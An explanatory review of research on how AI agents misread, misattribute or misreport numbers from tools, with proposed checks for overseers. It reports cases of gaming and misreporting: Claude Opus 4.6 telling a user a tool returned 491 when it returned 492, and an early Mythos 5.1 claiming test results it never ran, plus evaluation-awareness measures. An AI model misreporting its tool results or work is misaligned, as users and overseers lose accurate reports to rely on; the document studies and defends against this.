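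The researchers measured the pull of the anchor with $m$, the model's score for the correct choice minus its score for the choice that matched the anchor. When the anchor was present, $m$ fell on average in all four models, which means that the score for the matching choice rose relative to the score for the correct one.

A model consists of many components that pass information to one another, and the team ranked the connections by how much they seemed to affect the lead. They then ran the control prompt, kept only the top-ranked connections as they were, and gave everything else its activity from the anchored prompt. The share of the effect that those connections account for is

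$$f=\frac{m_{\text{kept}}-m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}}-m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

If the lead is 3 in the control run and 1 with the anchor, and keeping a few connections restores it to 2.8, then $f$ is (2.8 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.9.

The pathway is compact in some models and more spread out in others. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but only 41% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the Llama models, the most important connections start in the early layers and become much less important after the middle, while in the Qwen models they start in the middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues based their conclusion that anchoring is shallow on a Llama model, so it may not hold for other models.

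Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections, and connections found with one kind also worked well for the other. A single correction might therefore reduce both kinds of anchoring in a given model, but it might not survive further training. The top 5% of connections from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen accounted for 92% of the low-anchor effect in that version but 29% in the base model.

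These connections account for a score difference between two lettered choices, and a model that writes its own estimate may work differently. The study does show that information about an irrelevant number can pass through specific parts of a model. The sensor study's measures of influence could not show this for accelerometer readings.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 turned 492 into 491

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) contains the most detailed internal trace of a model mishandling a tool result. In automated tests, when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes misreported it, usually by giving the result it had expected. In one test, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

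In early checks, Anthropic's researchers found activity related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was lying. They drew an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model strengthen or weaken one another as it produces an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a concept, such as a number ending in 91.

The graph shows that the model had already worked out 491 before the tool call, while reading the user's description of the program the tool would run. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on that description. When the tool returned 492, a feature for "ends in 92" became active on the result. As the model began to report what the tool had returned, attention to the tool's result raised the probability of 492, but attention to the earlier calculation raised the probability of 491 more, so the model wrote 491.

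Features related to deception and false information then became active on the words after 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its description of the activations on the token after 491 included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

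Anthropic still interprets the substitution as unintended, and thinks the model then recognized that its report was misleading. In the graph, the 491 can be explained by the model copying an answer it had already calculated. The signs of deception that Anthropic describes in detail appeared in activity on later words, so they can't have caused the number.

That seems the most likely reading, but the graph doesn't show why the earlier calculation outweighed the tool's result, and something else in the model could have been the cause. The oracle's descriptions are also only loosely reliable. Another described the model as giving "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the right answer to the problem and was wrong only as a report of what the tool had returned.

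The model misreported where 491 came from. It was right to prefer that number, so this isn't under-use. But the user would believe that the tool had confirmed 491 and would never learn that the tool was broken. The same mechanism would do more harm if the earlier answer were wrong. For example, an agent that expected Brindle Foods to make a small profit could receive the correct -0.043 and tell the loan officer that the feed showed a profit.

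In the Seoul experiment, the Qwen reasoning models often had the right value too, but they reported the calculator's wrong one. The two cases look like the same competition with different outcomes, but this is a guess because nobody has published a comparable graph for the Qwen models.

### Why one trace doesn't give a rate

Anthropic calls the behaviour a pattern but doesn't report how often it happened. That figure can't be worked out from the graph, because the researchers chose the transcript for its odd result. Automated audits are good at finding rare behaviour, so an example to trace could come from behaviour that is either rare or common. In an audit of 4,100 sessions, something that happens in one session in a thousand has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, while something that happens in one in ten would appear about 410 times.

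One graph also can't show that other cases have the same cause. Anthropic would need to trace a sample of them, including runs in which the model reported 492 correctly, to learn what decides the outcome. Behavioural tests can cover many runs but don't show what happened inside the model. Soni's ToolFailBench, for example, gives the share of runs in which a model ignored a tool's result.

Anthropic's later *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers broader categories of behaviour. Its sections on misleading users and on the model's internals don't describe a repeat of the 492 case, but they include a score for misrepresenting files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models. That is encouraging, but the lower score could come from fewer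 invented user requests rather than more accurate reports of tool results.

Anthropic also used a classifier to flag training runs in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of Opus 4.6's runs and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. These rates cover false reports of any kind about the model's work, and they leave out less clear-cut cases.

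The September card describes a related case from an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, but it had no way to run code and had tested nothing. A tool that turns activations into sentences produced a description of the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In the Opus 4.6 case, a real result had conflicted with a calculated one. In this case there was no real result, so the model's internal activity was the main sign that it might have recognized the claim as false.

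Anthropic has since started to count internal states across many transcripts. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 does this for signs that the model thinks it is being tested, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal state appears to have shaped something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

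Anthropic could use the same procedure to count misreported tool results, but the count would depend on the scenarios in the audit. To estimate how often misreporting happens in ordinary work, it would have to collect normal runs in which a tool returned something unexpected and compare each report with the log.

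## What the traces of working agents show

The tests and experiments described so far each isolated one step, such as reading a table or accepting a number from a calculator. An agent that does a whole job can go wrong at any point, from choosing a source to writing its report. A trace records the run in order, including the tool calls, their results and any reasoning that the developer releases. Researchers can use it to find the first wrong step, see whether later steps repeated the mistake and check whether it changed the outcome. But a trace records only what happened in one run, so it often can't show why a step went wrong.

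### The right database and the wrong year

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked agents 500 questions that each had a single figure as the answer, such as the value of a German chemical company's raw materials at the end of 2020. They tested 14 configurations, which differed in the model, the use of extended reasoning, and whether the agent had a financial database as well as web search. The database belongs to Daloopa, a financial data company that employs both researchers. These are the shares of correct answers with extended reasoning, from January 2026:

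| Model | Web search only | Database and web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Claude's 19.8% mostly reflects questions it gave up on, rather than figures it misread. With web search alone, it gave up on 55% of the questions, so at most about a quarter could have ended in a misread figure. Its search tool returned only short excerpts, while the other two models could open whole pages and PDFs. In one typical case, a search excerpt gave a company's quarterly revenue as $45.2 billion, but Claude replied that it couldn't verify the exact figure, which is under-use if the excerpt was reliable.

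With the database, Claude still got 46 questions wrong. Kim and Huang traced each error to particular tool calls and reasoning steps. In 29 cases Claude had the wrong period, and in 9 it had the wrong series, such as gross production instead of net production. Only one was a sign error.

Most of the period errors came from the database's naming conventions, which the tool descriptions didn't explain. Daloopa names a financial year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". When asked about the year that ended in March 2023, the agent requested "2023FY" and received an accurate figure for the following year.

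Forecasts caused a similar problem because the database files each one under the period when the company announced it. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its 2022 financial year. Agents that requested that quarter got $60 million, which came from a later forecast.

In both examples the agent made its error before it received any data. The database returned what the agent had requested, and the agent copied it correctly, so a clearer table wouldn't have prevented either error.

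The lender's agent could make the same mistake. If Brindle Foods' financial year ran from April to March, "2026-Q3" could mean July to September 2026, October to December 2025 or October to December 2026, depending on the convention.

Kim and Huang expect that documenting the conventions would prevent most of the remaining errors. They haven't tested this, but Claude's results support it. Claude answered about 96% of questions correctly for companies whose financial year ends in December, but only 11 of 17 for non-US companies whose year ends in March.

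Agents also introduced errors into figures they had retrieved correctly. In one case, an agent found the right half-year figure and then wrongly adjusted it to fit calendar dates. Such errors were more common with extended reasoning, especially with Gemini.

Real tool errors were rare. Across the eight configurations with the database, the researchers attributed 22 of 524 wrong answers to faulty data, such as mislabelled series. The true number may be higher because the expected answers came from the same database. However, the researchers checked those answers against images of the original documents.

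Traces can also make an early failure look like the cause of a wrong answer when it isn't. Claude answered 92.9% of questions correctly when its first search of the database found the right series, and 76.6% when it didn't. The failed search might cause the wrong answer, but a hard question could also cause both. Kim and Huang favour the second explanation.

Repeating 58 of the failed searches without restricting the period gave a more direct test of why they had failed. Of these, 26 found the right series, so the period restriction had caused those failures. The other 32 still missed because the search words didn't match.

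### Accounting tasks with the right files

Each question in that test needed only one figure. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models much longer jobs, such as reconciling two sets of records or working out which expenses belong in a month's accounts. The 160 tasks involve ten invented companies and require an average of 7.5 files each. The agents had 91 tools for working with spreadsheets, PDFs, email and accounting software.

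Accountants wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but it met every criterion in only 9.5% of single attempts.

To find out what went wrong, the team took 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A language model gave each run one label from a list that the team had developed with accountants:

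| Main failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning about non-numerical information | 22 |
| Data handling | 16 |
| Forgetting a correct earlier result | 7 |
| Incomplete search | 6 |
| Misapplying an if-then rule | 5 |
| Ignoring a requirement | 5 |
| Missing information in a file it had retrieved | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Data handling here means that the agent understood the data but filtered, combined or totalled them incorrectly. None of the 74 runs was labelled with wrong arithmetic or with tool use, a category that includes misunderstanding what a tool returned.

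More often, the agents had the right documents and used them wrongly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of hotel room-nights but first subtracted the rooms out of service. In another task, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reported the floor area of one new lease as the company's total. The lease figure was real, so this error looks much like the misreadings in the table tests, however the run was labeled.

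In the seven cases of forgetting, the agent works out a correct figure and later drops or contradicts it. A test with a single tool return can't reveal this kind of failure. Checking that the agent read its sources correctly would also miss it, because the error happens after the reading.

One published trace shows how two failures can combine. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. The firm's ledger of these costs and the matching account in its books both showed a balance of zero, and the model concluded that the records agreed.

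The firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense, so the amount was missing from both places. The model found the bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees from the client. It read both zeros correctly but treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.

Benchek and colleagues classify the main failure in this run as incomplete information gathering and the reasoning error as secondary. A count that gives each run only one label leaves out the reasoning error, even though the model may have stopped gathering information because it wrongly treated the zero as reliable.

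The counts don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary bookkeeping. The team looked only at low-scoring runs, on tasks it had chosen partly because earlier frontier models did badly on them.

### Long chains of evidence

An early mistake can do more damage when many later steps depend on it. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 12 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$).

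*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 102 research questions that require an average of 12.1 intermediate conclusions. One question starts with a picture of a Penguin book cover. The system has to identify a tower at Oxford's Bodleian Library and a designer connected with Penguin's logo, then calculate the number of years between the tower's completion in 1619 and the designer's graduation in 1956, which is 337. A wrong identification at any step would probably give a different number, even if the subtraction were correct.

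GPT-5.5 got the most final answers right, at 43.1%. Across all the systems, the share of required conclusions that were wrong or missing rose from 48.8% in the first third of the chain to 69.3% in the last. Early errors that spread would produce this rise, but the later conclusions may also be harder to reach. Guo and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't prove earlier failures caused later ones.

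A language model then labelled the reason for each of the 17,409 failures. The most common label was "knowledge override", which means that the system ignored evidence and answered from memory:

| Type of system | Knowledge override | Faulty reasoning | Tool failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with web search | 38.6% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| Models without web search | 27.4% | 29.8% | 0.3% |
| Dedicated research systems | 43.5% | 16.9% | 2.4% |
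| Agents in the DeerFlow framework | 19.4% | 8.6% | 39.9% |
| All systems | 33.8% | 20.6% | 7.2% |

These figures are much weaker evidence of widespread under-use than they appear to be, including for systems built for research, where the apparent under-use is greatest. The labelling model was given the submitted answers instead of the tool logs, so its labels can't reliably separate evidence a system ignored from evidence it never found. A conclusion also counted as failed if the answer left it out, and it is hard to tell from an omission what caused it.

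The label is also defined in terms of visual evidence, and fewer than a third of the questions involve numerical steps. The 33.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents replace a tool's number with a remembered one. Soni's ToolFailBench gives better evidence because it compares each answer with the value the tool returned.

### The same mistake under different labels

The three sets of counts are hard to compare because the same error can have a different label in each. When an agent requests the wrong financial year from Daloopa's database, Kim and Huang call the error period confusion. Under the definitions in APEX-Accounting, it could count as using a tool incorrectly, because the agent chose the right tool but sent it the wrong year, or as ignoring a requirement, since that label covers time periods. Under Guo and colleagues' labels, it would probably count as faulty reasoning,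 or as knowledge override if the agent had assumed the usual convention from memory.

The absence of tool-use failures in the accounting runs is compatible with the large share of period errors in the database test. The accounting agents may have made fewer such mistakes, or their mistakes may have been recorded under another label.

The software around the model also affects how agents fail. In the DeerFlow agents, two fifths of all failures were labelled as tool failures, such as blocked websites and timeouts. This label was rare for the other systems, most of which used their providers' own search tools or had none.

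### Trading on numbers with real money

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a contest called Alpha Arena. Every two or three minutes, its software sent each model a prompt with current prices, market indicators and account balances, and the model decided whether to trade. The models made no tool calls and received no news, so they had to rely on these numbers.

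Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four of the six models lost money and that ChatGPT lost 63% of its funds. These losses aren't evidence that the models misread anything, because a trader who reads every price correctly can still lose money.

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Their results looked much like the models'. The contest therefore gives no sign of trading skill, but it can't show whether the models misread the data or the data contained little to help anyone predict prices.

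Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives better evidence of misreading. Early prompts, written while the team was developing the contest, listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the lists as oldest to newest, even though the prompts explained the order. The error stopped when the team reversed the lists.

This mistake can reverse the apparent trend. In one later prompt, ten Bitcoin prices rise from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50. An agent that read them backwards would see a drop of $256. Brindle Foods' margin fell from 2.1% to -4.3% over its last two periods, which the same mistake would turn into a recovery.

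Reversing the lists fixed the problem, so their order was very probably the cause. But Nof1 doesn't report how often the error occurred. The error probably doesn't explain the losses in the contest, since a prompt from less than two days after trading began already lists the oldest data first.

The prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and the models sometimes made the right assumption and sometimes hesitated. Defining the terms solved the problem. Nof1 also reports that the models were very sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the prompt, but gives no measurements.

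In the table tests, by contrast, switching between Markdown and HTML made little difference to stronger models, probably because markup doesn't change what a number means. A reversed list or an unclear name can make the model misinterpret the number.

Another error began with a number that a smaller Qwen model had written itself. The model entered a trade at 4,463.70 and planned to take its profit at 4,477.47, which it described as a gain of 0.5%. The gain at that price is only about 0.3%, and a 0.5% gain would need a price of about 4,486. When the model later reread its plan, it found the mismatch and kept the trade open instead of taking the profit.

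Nof1 also published the reasoning behind one successful trade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 Bitcoin at $108,026, and the price reached the model's target of $111,000 within 16 hours, a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

In the same reasoning, Claude described another cryptocurrency, ether, as trading above its "20-day moving average". The 20-period averages in the prompt's Bitcoin data cover either one hour or a little over three days. If the ether data had the same format, Claude got the time span wrong. The error probably did no harm because Claude didn't trade ether at that point, but profits and losses are both poor evidence of how well a model read its data.

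### Correct readings and unsupported causes

An agent can also read a number correctly and then give an explanation that the number doesn't support. Suppose the lender's agent correctly reports Brindle's margin as -4.3% but adds that rising ingredient costs caused the loss, although it has seen no data on ingredients. The loan officer may then believe an explanation that nobody has checked.

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 14,922 explanations of data from phones and other devices, collected in three studies of American college students. They picked days when a student had moved less, slept less or reported a lower mood than usual, and asked three small models what might have happened. The models answered single prompts and weren't working as agents.

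Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each explanation against a list of 16 ways to go beyond the evidence. With an ordinary prompt, the average explanation went beyond it in two or three of these ways. The most common problem was giving a cause that the evidence didn't support, such as stress or a disrupted routine. The models almost never got the order of events wrong.

Zhu and colleagues report that the models often described the unusual day correctly before adding such a cause, but they don't give a rate for correct readings. None of the 16 checks covers misquoted numbers.

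The ordinary prompt also invited speculation, because it asked for a cause that the data usually couldn't establish. The researchers count even a cautious suggestion, such as "may suggest stress", as going beyond the evidence when nothing in the data points to stress, though some readers would accept it as a reasonable guess. The boundary isn't always clear to people either. When two of the researchers separately reviewed 100 explanations, they agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation went beyond the evidence.

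A second prompt told the models to keep to the evidence, mention missing data and separate observations from guesses. It reduced the average number of problems by about 40%, but the effect varied between models. In one of the three studies, GPT-5-nano's average fell from 3.4 problems to 1.3, while Qwen-2.5-7B's fell only from 2.7 to 2.4.

Giving the models more data helped less reliably. In the same study, with the ordinary prompt, adding phone use, conversations, class schedules and deadlines left the average almost unchanged. A deadline near a bad night's sleep makes stress a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the student was stressed.

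## Can people and programs catch the errors?

A program can check an agent's report by searching the agent's logs for each number, but it can miss a number that the agent has mislabeled. If the lender's agent reports a third-quarter margin of -4.3% for Brindle Foods, the program can find -0.043 in a tool return. But if the agent reports the second-quarter margin, 2.1%, as the third quarter's, the program finds 0.021 in the same return and accepts the report.

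### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of mistake in research papers written by AI agents. The papers came from a public benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems. The benchmark includes the agents' files, so the researchers could compare the numbers in a paper with the results its agent had recorded.

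The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 matched the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment, and 6 didn't appear at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are in the agent's files but belong to something else.

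Some of the 47 are clearly misattributed. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from another run. In another case, the only match for a reported 1.57 was a step's running time in seconds in a log, which could easily be a coincidence. The agents' files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values also matched something in them. Most invented numbers would therefore look misattributed, so we can't tell from the 81% how many numbers the agents made up.

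Searching for a value was a poor check in the two samples, where it accepted 87% and 95% of the numbers that had no proper support.

### A checker that compares the surrounding words

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker with two levels. The first searches for values that round to the reported number. The second compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching value, such as its field name and file path. If $C$ is the set of words around the reported number and $E$ is the set attached to a recorded value, the score is

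$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets of words are identical and 0 if they share no words. The best match must score at least 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim, each with a slightly different number. If the claimed number is 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if it scores higher than every decoy, because a match means little if nearby wrong numbers fit just as well.

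In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a value labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 values. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were correctly attributed. On submissions set aside for a final test, it was correct on 27 of 29. The word score alone was just as precise on the labeled numbers, but it certified 18.9% of deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys cut that to 1.3%, so they mainly protect against invented numbers.

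To reach this precision, the checker certifies only about a third of the correctly attributed numbers. In the final test, an estimated 57% of the numbers it didn't certify were correctly attributed. A correct number can fail, for example, when its sentence reports several results, because many of the words don't match any single one of them. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the number, not evidence that it is wrong.

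The checker can also confuse values described by similar words. Suppose the words around Brindle's reported margin are "Brindle", "net", "margin" and "2026-Q3", and those attached to 0.021 are "Brindle", "net", "margin" and "2026-Q2". The sets share three of five different words, so the score is 3/(√5 × √4), or about 0.67. None of the decoys, which run from 1.1% to 3.1%, matches anything in the return. The checker would certify the second-quarter margin as the third quarter's, because one wrong word lowers the score only a little, even when that word identifies the quarter.

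The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labelers saw. It recognized 95% of the correctly attributed numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the model and the checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and having a model sort the rest for human review.

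### Following one number through its record

A program can catch the wrong quarter if it compares the period separately instead of counting shared words. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 540 questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It tested three agents, each of which worked in four logged stages: retrieving documents, extracting facts, calculating and writing the report.

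Each number in a report gets a record with five fields:

- The source is the exact place in the document where the number appears.
- The stated binding is what the report takes the number to mean: its entity, concept, period, unit and scope. Scope distinguishes, for example, one firm from a group of firms.
- The reference binding is what the number at that place actually means.
- The derivation shows whether the agent copied the number or calculated it, and from what.
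- The first-visible stage is the earliest stage whose output disagrees with the reference answer.

A scoring program then gives three verdicts. Value passes if the digits and arithmetic match the source. Binding passes if the report uses the number with its correct meaning. Support passes if the source is authoritative and backs both the value and the meaning.

Suppose Brindle's accounts print third-quarter revenue as 200,000 under the heading "in thousands of dollars". One agent correctly reports $200 million. Another overlooks the heading and reports $0.2 million:

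| Part of the record | Report of $200 million | Report of $0.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Revenue row, 2026-Q3 column | Revenue row, 2026-Q3 column |
| Stated binding | Brindle Foods, revenue, 2026-Q3, thousands of dollars, whole company | Brindle Foods, revenue, 2026-Q3, dollars, whole company |
| Reference binding | Brindle Foods, revenue, 2026-Q3, thousands of dollars, whole company | Brindle Foods, revenue, 2026-Q3, thousands of dollars, whole company |
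| Derivation | Copied | Copied |
| First-visible stage | No error | Calculation |
| Value | Pass | Pass |
| Binding | Pass | Fail, wrong unit |
| Support | Pass | Fail |

The second report passes the value check because that check is designed to ignore factors of 1,000. The binding check covers unit errors. The error first appears at the calculation stage, where the agent chooses a scale. If the agent had noted the wrong unit when it copied the figure, the error would first appear at extraction.

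Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake with a JPMorgan table printed in dollars, reporting $542 as "$0.54 million". Reports of institutional investors' holdings are even easier to misread, because their unit changed from thousands of dollars to dollars on January 3, 2023.

Across all the questions, the agents rarely got the digits wrong:

| Agent | Value passes | Binding passes | Value passes but binding fails | Share of failing claims with this error |
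|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 68% |

When asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group of investment firms held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. Only one firm in the group held that number, and the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about group totals, binding passed for only 42% to 49% of claims, although these questions cover nine groups.

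The last column partly reflects a broad definition, which includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54% without calculated results that simply missed the reference answer.

The Point72 error first became visible at extraction, as did two other errors that Zhu and colleagues present in detail. Three examples are too few to show where most errors start. An error that first appears at extraction may also have an earlier cause, because an agent may extract the wrong figure when its search never found the right one. In a separate trial with standard queries, the search found all the necessary text for only 57% of questions.

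At first, 172 of 224 sampled failures were the scoring program's own mistakes, such as counting a refusal to answer as a missing answer. Fixing these mistakes raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8%, even though Claude's answers stayed the same. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims, and the results suggest that about 20% of the remaining binding failures were correct and about 5% of the passes were wrong.

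A lender couldn't run this program on its own agent as is. The program needs reference answers prepared in advance. It also ignores signs when it compares answers with them, so a rise reported as a fall can pass both the value and the binding checks. For Brindle, the lender would have to add a sign check and have its tools return the company, period and unit with every number.

### When a number has no source

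A claim may be true even if a program can't find a source for it. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) audited 18 agent setups on 230 financial requests, checking separately whether claims had a source and whether they were true. An auditing model first checked whether anything the agent had retrieved supported a claim, then whether other evidence confirmed or contradicted it. A claim counted as a hallucination only if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it and the other evidence contradicted it.

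If every claim without recorded support had been treated as an error, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, depending on the setup. About 16% of GPT-6 Astra's claims had no recorded support, but the auditor confirmed more than nine in ten of those and contradicted only 0.2%. At the other extreme, in one setup with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the auditor confirmed 43% of the unsupported claims, contradicted 18% and couldn't settle the rest.

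These rates cover all factual claims, including textbook definitions that an agent can reasonably give from memory. A missing source is much more worrying for a claim about Brindle's latest margin, which the model can't have learned in training.

A claim can have a source and still be false. One agent reported that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970, a figure it had copied from someone's reading notes on an investment book. The book's figure is about 2.5%. The audit still classed the claim as grounded because the mistake was in the notes.

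### Rules for what an agent may report

An agent's software can also check numbers before anyone sees them. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a trading agent that can support a reported number only with evidence that a tool or calculation engine produced. Files the model wrote don't count, so it can't write a number into a file and then cite the file. Each number must also match the run it refers to. If the agent calculates a new figure, the software checks the formula and looks for evidence behind every input.

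When a number fails a check, the software can look for more evidence or ask the model to revise its draft. If that doesn't work, it removes the number or withholds the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the evidence rules on 24 claims about two simulated trading strategies. Eight claims were correct, eight gave one strategy's result as the other's, and eight were invented. The full rules accepted all the correct claims and rejected the rest. A version that only searched for the value accepted all eight swapped results.

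The test is small, and its errors are easy to define. In four trials with a real model, the rules were less reliable. The model saved correct results every time, but the software released only one complete answer. It removed figures from two others, and in the fourth trial the agent declined to confirm the results it had saved. The checks also took time. The model finished its calculations and saved its files within 21 seconds, but the trials lasted 35 to 57 seconds.

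The rules don't guarantee that a number has the right unit or interpretation. Both reports on option prices gave theta, the value an option loses as time passes, as an annual figure, but the tool had returned a daily one. A reader would underestimate the loss by a factor of 365, or about 250 if the tool counted only trading days.

### Human reviewers who see the AI's answer

A loan officer who reviews an agent's report usually sees the agent's number first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's number affected 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the estimates in each round had a 10-second countdown.

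The AI was a working system whose cell detections were highly accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the others.

The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice may explain some of the drop, since the AI always came in the second round.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Average accuracy improved even though these switches introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

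The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all estimates. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, because only those could produce a harmful switch. But people don't give exactly the same estimate twice, so some estimates would probably have crossed the threshold even without the AI. The experts never repeated the task without it, so the number is unknown.

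To measure anchoring, the researchers predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's number. With the first estimate held fixed, the final estimate was 4.4 points higher for each 10-point increase in the AI's number. This difference was 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 points with it.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The AI and the experts were estimating the same true percentage, so a second estimate made without the AI would also tend to agree with the AI's number. A weight of 0.44 is also not necessarily too high, because the best weight is 0.5 if the AI and the expert are about equally accurate and make independent errors. The experts still moved towards the AI when its predictions were poor, though by less, and this is a clearer sign of a problem.

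More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, or about 0.18 from the least experienced group to the most.

An agent's error should be easier to catch for a loan officer who has the tool return, because the officer can read the margin exactly, while these pathologists had to judge a percentage by eye. But unlike the pathologists, an officer usually hasn't made an estimate beforehand, and one who sees only the agent's sentence has nothing to check it against.

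### What an overseer can do

Each check catches different errors in the Brindle example:

| Error | Search for the value in the logs | Compare value, sign, period and unit with the logs | Compare with an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the second quarter's 2.1% as the third quarter's | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The feed returns -0.043, but the agent reports 4.3% | Catches it only if the search includes the sign | Catches it | Catches it |
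| The feed returns 0.043, and the agent reports 4.3% | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The agent reports -4.3% correctly but invents a cause | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the source covers causes |

None of the log checks works unless the tools' raw returns are kept. Zhou and colleagues had only partial records for two products, and the auditor could trace only 1% and 12% of those products' claims to retrieved evidence, though it confirmed most of the claims from other sources. With complete logs, a program could have caught Claude Opus 4.6 reporting 491 when the tool had returned 492. Keeping raw returns takes storage and processing time, and carries the risk of holding confidential data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had to leave out 16 of 135 submissions because they were too large to store and 15 more because they took too long to check. Logs also help only if someone compares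 them with the report.

**Code can help check meanings and units.** It is probably safest for software to copy each number into the report with its company, period and unit, so the model never retypes it. The model can still choose the wrong field, so a program should compare these labels with the request. Writing the rules takes the most work. The reference answers in *NumTrace* depend on 216 rules, and other experts could reasonably have chosen 194 of them differently. Matching labels can also hide a misunderstanding. With the financial years in Daloopa's database, the number's label matched the request, but the request was for the wrong year.

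Before a high-stakes action, a second reader, either a person or a model, should interpret the tool's raw output without seeing the first answer, which might anchor their own. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but their results are a good reason to try it.

Suppose two readers each misread 5% of tool results independently, and the feed is wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 reviews, the first reader makes about 50 mistakes, but both readers misread the same result only two or three times. They disagree about 95 times, and someone has to settle each disagreement. Nearly all of the 10 wrong numbers from the feed still get through, because both readers copy them.

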